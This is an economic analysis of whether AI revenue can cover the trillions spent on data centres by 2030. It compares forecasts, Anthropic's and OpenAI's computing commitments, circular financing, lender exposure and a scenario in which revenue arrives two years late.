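The research company Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, and to wait until at least the end of 2032 for that return (Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

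Callum Williams of The Economist published an analysis in July 2026 and later compared several independent estimates of how much AI must earn to justify the spending. Bernstein and Cummings report that the estimates were surprisingly close, ranging from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Annual or total | Which companies | Return | Chip life |
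|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion | Annual, by 2030 | Whole industry | None set; spending is 25% of revenue | Not used |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion | Annual, by 2031 | Whole industry | None set; spending is 25% of revenue | Not used |
| Bernstein and Cummings, money already spent | $2.4–3.8 trillion | Total over six years | Six companies | Break even, or match existing businesses | 5–6 years |
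| Bernstein and Cummings, with plans to 2030 | $13.1–18.7 trillion | Total over ten years | The same six | Break even, or match existing businesses | 5–6 years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026–27 spending | $1.42 trillion | Total, 2028–2030 | The same six | 15% | 5 years |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion | Total through 2030 | Data-centre owners worldwide | 12% | – |
| The Economist's comparison | $2.4–3 trillion | Annual, by 2030 | Varies | Varies | Varies |

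To compare the methods, suppose the industry's spending levels off at $1.5 trillion a year, the amount Bain expects by 2031. In Goldman's calculation, revenue is about 1.7 times depreciation, and depreciation eventually equals yearly spending if spending stays level. Cahn's rule sets revenue at twice the cost of the data centres. Bernstein and Cummings require between $2 and $3.20 of future revenue for every dollar already spent.

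| Method | Revenue per dollar of spending | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $1.70 | $2.6 trillion |
| Cahn | $2 | $3 trillion |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $2–3.20 | $3–4.8 trillion |
| Bain | $4 | $6 trillion |

The optimists and pessimists are closer than their headlines suggest. Even by Goldman's method, AI must earn $2.6 trillion a year if annual spending reaches $1.5 trillion and stays there. Bain's figure is the highest because its ratio leaves 75 cents of every dollar of revenue for running costs, staff, research and profit, whereas depreciation alone takes 58 cents in Goldman's calculation. Bain's ratio may suit a whole industry that includes software companies with large payrolls, but it is too strict for a company that only rents out chips.

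Estimates also differ in whose revenue they count. Gartner counts only the money that reaches data-centre owners, and expects that to be no more than 30% of what customers spend on AI. On that basis, customers would have to spend at least $28 trillion by 2030 for the owners to get their $8.5 trillion. Anthropic has been spending 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. If all AI companies did the same, customers would have to spend $15 trillion.

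Gartner's 2030 cut-off is also a problem because a chip bought that year should keep earning until about 2035. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending between 2025 and 2030, only $1 trillion less than the revenue it says the owners need. That leaves very little for running costs and a 12% return, so Gartner may already be assuming that some of the later spending will be recovered after 2030.

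### Can revenue grow fast enough?

AI revenue has done better than many sceptics expected. According to Goldman, investors now largely agree that the hyperscalers' spending from 2023 to 2025 will earn good returns, perhaps better than they had hoped. Growth usually slows as companies get bigger, but the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster. It tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By late August 2026 it had risen another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion (You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*).

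If these two companies had to supply the entire $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion, they would need to slightly more than double their revenue every year until the end of 2030. They have been growing much faster than that. Bernstein and Cummings also give an easier target, using the broadest definition of AI revenue. On that measure, the industry needs five to six times its current revenue, which means growth of about 50% to 57% a year for four years.

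Growth this fast is hard to sustain at such a size. Anthropic's sales appear to have barely grown over the summer of 2026, and one slow quarter matters more when the target assumes doubling every year. PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* calculates that 4.9 billion people paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. At that price, $2.4 trillion would take 10 billion subscribers, more than the world's population of about 8 billion.

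Businesses will therefore have to pay for most of it. Patel estimates that employers worldwide pay over $50 trillion a year in wages, so $3 trillion would be about 6% of that. It is easy to imagine businesses spending that much if AI can do a large part of people's jobs, but very hard if most firms keep using it for an hour or two a week.

Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but "not in this super-accelerated timeline", so he disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing. If the industry needs $2.4 trillion a year by 2030 but its revenue takes six years to grow fivefold instead of four, the technology will have succeeded, but many of the chips bought for 2030 will have earned too little for much of their useful lives.

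### What if companies stop building?

The biggest requirements depend on spending that hasn't happened yet. If the six companies Bernstein and Cummings studied bought nothing more, they would need $2.4 trillion to break even instead of $13.1 trillion. A company that sees weak demand in 2027 can order fewer chips for 2028, even for a building it has already finished. British railway investors in the 1840s had much less freedom to cut back because they owed instalments on unfinished lines.

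Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion figure already allows for many cancellations. He assumes developers will never complete 227 gigawatts of proposed capacity, which is more than he expects them to finish by 2032.

But cutting back doesn't reduce what companies need to earn on chips they already have. It may also reduce their revenue, because customers move quickly to better models, which take a lot of computing to produce. Each company also has good reason to keep building while its competitors do, even if all of them would be better off spending less.

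So far, companies have revised their plans upwards. Zhao reports that since the start of 2026, analysts have raised their forecasts of the five main hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 by 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. If the companies have to cut back, they will have to stop a much larger construction programme than investors expected a year ago.

### Earnings that nobody labels as AI

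AI can also pay for itself by improving companies' existing businesses. Suppose a company sells $200 billion of advertising a year, and AI raises those sales by 10% by helping it choose better adverts. An estimate that counts only sales of AI services would miss the extra $20 billion, because none of the company's customers bought an AI product.

AI may be worth buying even if it doesn't raise revenue. If a search company would otherwise lose $30 billion of advertising to chatbots, spending $10 billion a year on AI to keep it is a good investment. The company's accounts would show higher costs and flat sales, as they would if the investment had failed. To tell the difference, an investor would have to know what the company would have earned without AI.

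These gains could be large. Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) estimates how much of the world's business profit AI could affect by 2035, and attributes 75% of the opportunity and disruption to innovation and competition rather than productivity. But "at stake" includes profits that one company takes from another. If Google and Meta both use AI to win the same advertiser, they can't both count the sale as a return on their spending. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business for AI to improve, so they have to earn the money by selling AI.

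### If faster progress enlarges the market

All these targets would look modest if AI made the economy grow much faster. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy in which AI can set off rare productivity booms. In its scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy. Even 8% of today's American economy is about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly what the companies need.

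Faster progress wouldn't help every investor equally. Better software can make old chips worth more, but better chips make older ones lose value sooner. Competition could also pass most of the gain to customers, so AI could add trillions of dollars to GDP while the companies that paid for the data centres still missed their targets.

The model also can't show investors whether the companies are right to spend so much. Wachter and Wachter chose the size of the boom to match the rise in investment that forecasters expect through 2027, and found that each boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They reasoned that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow with their spending, so the spending reveals what they expect. If the companies are building too much, their excess spending would make the calculated boom bigger.

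## Who would lose, and how soon, if AI revenue came late?

Shareholders would lose first, because share prices fall as soon as investors expect a delay. The companies most at risk are data-centre owners with large debts and companies that need new money every year, such as OpenAI. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, but it could probably survive two years without any growth in revenue. The largest cloud companies could survive too, mainly by buying less from their suppliers.

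### Who has promised what to whom

AI customers have committed to far less than the companies that serve them. A business that uses Anthropic's models usually pays by usage and can stop at short notice. Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing, much of it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft under contracts that last seven to ten years. Those companies buy chips from manufacturers such as Nvidia and rent many of their buildings from data-centre owners, who borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies.

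OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so lenders would not finance large data centres backed only by their promises to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh says they in effect rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. If an AI company stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes rent on the data centre.

### Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). After a day of trading, the company was worth $1.76 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

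Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was an accounting charge. According to Global Rift, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments. If an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note that converts into shares, and those shares become worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. The other shareholders do lose out, because they will own a smaller part of the company.

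Anthropic's operations lost $693 million in the half-year, about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Bernstein and Cummings put its 2025 loss at $1.76 per dollar of revenue.

Its commitments are a bigger risk than its losses. A Reuters report, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, lists those in the draft prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
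| Equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Mostly not |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No; similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

These add up to $518 billion. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments make up 80% of that, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

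Anthropic's commitments to all its computing suppliers had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google computing for 2028 to 2031, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had also risen to $44.9 billion, though Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

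Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has larger commitments and less money to meet them. Sam Altman has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 annualized to about $23 billion. Its operating margin was about −122%, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so it lost about $1.22 for each dollar of revenue.

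OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until 2029 or 2030. Analysts at HSBC estimated that its plans would cost about $207 billion more than it had secured. OpenAI hasn't published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell how many of its commitments it could cancel or postpone.

### The cloud companies

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026 it was −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left for the quarter, partly because it couldn't build data centres as fast as planned.

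The investment firm PIMCO estimates that capital expenditure will take about 94% of the five largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that the largest technology companies already spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. Either way, the companies have little or no cash left for dividends and share buybacks unless they borrow. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle borrowed $326 billion in 2026, about three times the previous year's total.

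9fin, a credit news service, counted $3.5 trillion of obligations at a group of hyperscalers, chip makers and satellite operators, and found that 77% was off their balance sheets. Much of that 77% is leases that haven't started. Microsoft's commitments for such leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in a year.

The Bank of England puts the debts and commitments of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. The total includes promises to buy equipment and rent buildings, which the companies will be able to use. It is not a forecast of losses, as Faisal (2026) stresses in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

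### The lenders

More than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028 will come from outside investors, according to Morgan Stanley estimates that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. Private credit funds would supply about $800 billion, company bonds $200 billion, and securities backed by data centres' income $150 billion.

Meta, for example, sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to Blue Owl, a private credit firm. A separate company then borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, and Meta agreed to rent the site.

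Meta's rental agreement consists of five four-year leases, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese account of an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. If Meta doesn't renew, it has to pay under a guarantee of the site's value. Under current accounting rules, it may not have to record either the rent for future renewals or the guarantee payment as debt.

With debt at 90% of the assets' value, a 10% fall in that value wipes out the owners' stake. The project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so it could fall by

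1 − 1 ÷ 1.15 = 13%

before the project ran short of cash. Meta's guarantee gives lenders considerable protection, since Meta has large advertising profits.

Lenders to data centres with weaker tenants have less protection. Oracle has $260 billion of future lease commitments (The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*) and has promised OpenAI a lot of computing. Blue Owl and JPMorgan put about $13 billion, including $10 billion of debt, into a company that owns one of Oracle's sites for OpenAI, according to the technology site Fudzilla. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to find another customer or pay the rent itself.

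Van Nieuwerburgh says investors have lent about $1.4 trillion through such structures, and that banks hold about half of it. He thinks it is too early to call this a danger to the whole financial system. He is more worried that nobody can easily see who would bear the losses.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, gives a similar warning. It calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others.

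### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. AMD, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with more than $20 billion of computing capacity. In round numbers:

1. AMD pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares.
2. Anthropic pays AMD $20 billion for computing.
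3. AMD reports $20 billion of sales, but its cash rises by only $15 billion before the cost of making the chips.

AMD owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares in return for its money, so if Anthropic's revenue came late, AMD could lose both sales and part of its investment. Suppose Anthropic managed to halve its order and its shares also lost half their value. AMD would miss out on $10 billion of sales and lose $2.5 billion on its investment. Bernstein and Cummings see the same danger for the hyperscalers and Nvidia, which own large stakes in AI companies that are also their customers.

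Anthropic needs to get most of the money it has promised Amazon from other sources. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Together, these investments would equal 12% of the promised $110 billion. Such circular financing can exaggerate demand and make losses worse, but it doesn't account for most of the computing that Anthropic has ordered.

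### If revenue came two years late

Suppose AI revenue stopped growing in October 2026 and started again two years later.

**Share prices would fall within days.** If investors wanted a return of 12% a year and expected all of Anthropic's profits to arrive two years later than before, the company's value would drop to

$1.76 trillion ÷ 1.12² = $1.40 trillion

That is a loss of about $360 billion, assuming no one doubts the profits will come. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week of November 2026, then partly recovered (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

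**The AI companies' computing bills would come next.** Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brings this to about $213 billion if nearly all of the proceeds go to the company. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The table uses an assumed $20 billion a year for staff and other costs, and spreads the commitments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 evenly over that period.

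| Year from October 2026 | Computing bill | Cash left if revenue stays at $68 billion | Cash left if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $71 billion | $190 billion | $156 billion |
| Second | $117 billion | $121 billion | $53 billion |
| Third | $117 billion | $52 billion | None |
| Fourth | $117 billion | None | None |

Anthropic would get through the two years even if its revenue halved. If revenue stayed at $68 billion and then doubled in the third year, the company would roughly cover its costs. If revenue never grew, including the extra Google computing would make the cash run out almost a year sooner. Even if the cash lasted, Anthropic would be much poorer, and it might struggle to keep up with competitors if it stopped ordering more computing.

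OpenAI would have to raise money from investors who had just lost a lot on AI shares. If they refused, it would have to cut its research or persuade suppliers to wait for payment.

**Cloud companies would cut their orders within months.** They would still owe payment for equipment already ordered, interest on their bonds, and rent on each new building as its lease began, but they could stop ordering chips for later years. PIMCO's figures put the five largest cloud companies' capital expenditure at about $690 billion in 2026 and imply operating cash flow of about $734 billion. Cutting capital expenditure by a quarter would raise the cash left after that spending from about $44 billion to about $217 billion.

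Their suppliers would lose $173 billion of sales. Nvidia has promised to buy $119 billion of goods and services, so it could have to pay for parts it no longer needed.

**Owners who need to refinance would run into trouble next.** The owner of a data centre on a long lease to Meta or Microsoft can wait, because the tenant keeps paying. A neocloud that has borrowed against its chips may have to refinance when the chips are worth less than the loan. Banks also provide credit lines to some of the separate companies, or vehicles, that own data centres. A note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned that lenders could face "refinancing pressures at the vehicle level", a withdrawal of private credit, or demands for payment under guarantees (Insurance Journal (2026)).

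**Late AI revenue would hurt the wider economy by reducing investment and spending.** Van Nieuwerburgh said that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers", according to Columbia Business School. That probably overstates the damage, because most of the equipment is imported. Furman's estimate of the boom's effect on American GDP was so small for the same reason. Chip and memory makers in other countries would therefore bear much of the loss if spending were cut.

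Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute adds that people spend less when their shares lose value. If American households permanently lost $4 trillion and cut their yearly spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $80 billion a year, about 0.25% of GDP. The Bank of England thinks that in a severe shock, investors might also have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses on AI shares.

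### Why the losses might be contained

The companies spending the most on AI still make large profits from advertising, software and retail. Computing capacity is also scarce enough that customers pay to use even six-year-old chips, so if an AI company gave up capacity, some buyers would probably take it. They might pay much less for it, though, if the whole industry had ordered too much.

Suppliers would also have good reason to renegotiate. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and would rather accept smaller payments over a longer period than bankrupt it. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. If a data-centre owner failed, another company could buy the site cheaply and keep it running, as new owners did with telecom networks after 2001, though the chips would lose value during the sale.

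In January 2026, the BIS judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, provided that AI companies met investors' high expectations for their earnings (*Financing the AI boom*, 2026). It made that judgment before most of the year's borrowing, but the Bank of England found that the November fall in share prices had caused little trouble in other markets.

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, expects AI revenue to be $660 billion in 2030, but it would need to be nearly $780 billion to cover costs and satisfy investors. He blames the gap on the time businesses need to adopt AI, price competition, and chips that soon become obsolete. He estimates the shortfall after tax at about 12% of all the money invested in AI, or 18% of what shareholders invested (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). If he is right, shareholders could absorb the whole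 loss and lenders as a group would be repaid. Individual lenders could still lose money, because some projects have much more debt than others.

### Early signs of trouble or relief

*The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) suggests that investors watch how fully companies use their data centres, how much cash they generate, how easily they can sell debt, and how many sites have power. Chip rents and Anthropic's accounts add more specific measurements.

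| What to watch | Recent figure | Trouble | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue | 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 48 in the second | Keeps rising | Falls as revenue catches up |
| Anthropic's contracted future sales | $10.8 billion in June 2026 | Customers refuse long contracts | Grow faster than its commitments |
| Rent for an H100 chip | $2.74 an hour in October 2026 | Falls while many chips sit idle | Holds up as new chips arrive |
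| Cloud companies' free cash flow | Negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Stays negative as growth in cloud sales slows | Recovers without cuts in investment |
| Cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt | Had risen by March 2026, mostly for those with lower credit ratings | Rises at the strongest companies too | Falls even as they borrow more |
| New data centres | Some of Microsoft's rented capacity is late | Finished sites have no power or no tenant | Sites open on time and fill quickly |

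Chip rents and the cost of debt insurance, an indicator taken from BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, are probably the most useful early signs, because they can change daily, while companies publish their accounts only quarterly. A fall in rents alone doesn't show weak demand, since rents also fall when better chips arrive. It would be more worrying if owners also had more idle chips and cloud companies were cutting their orders.
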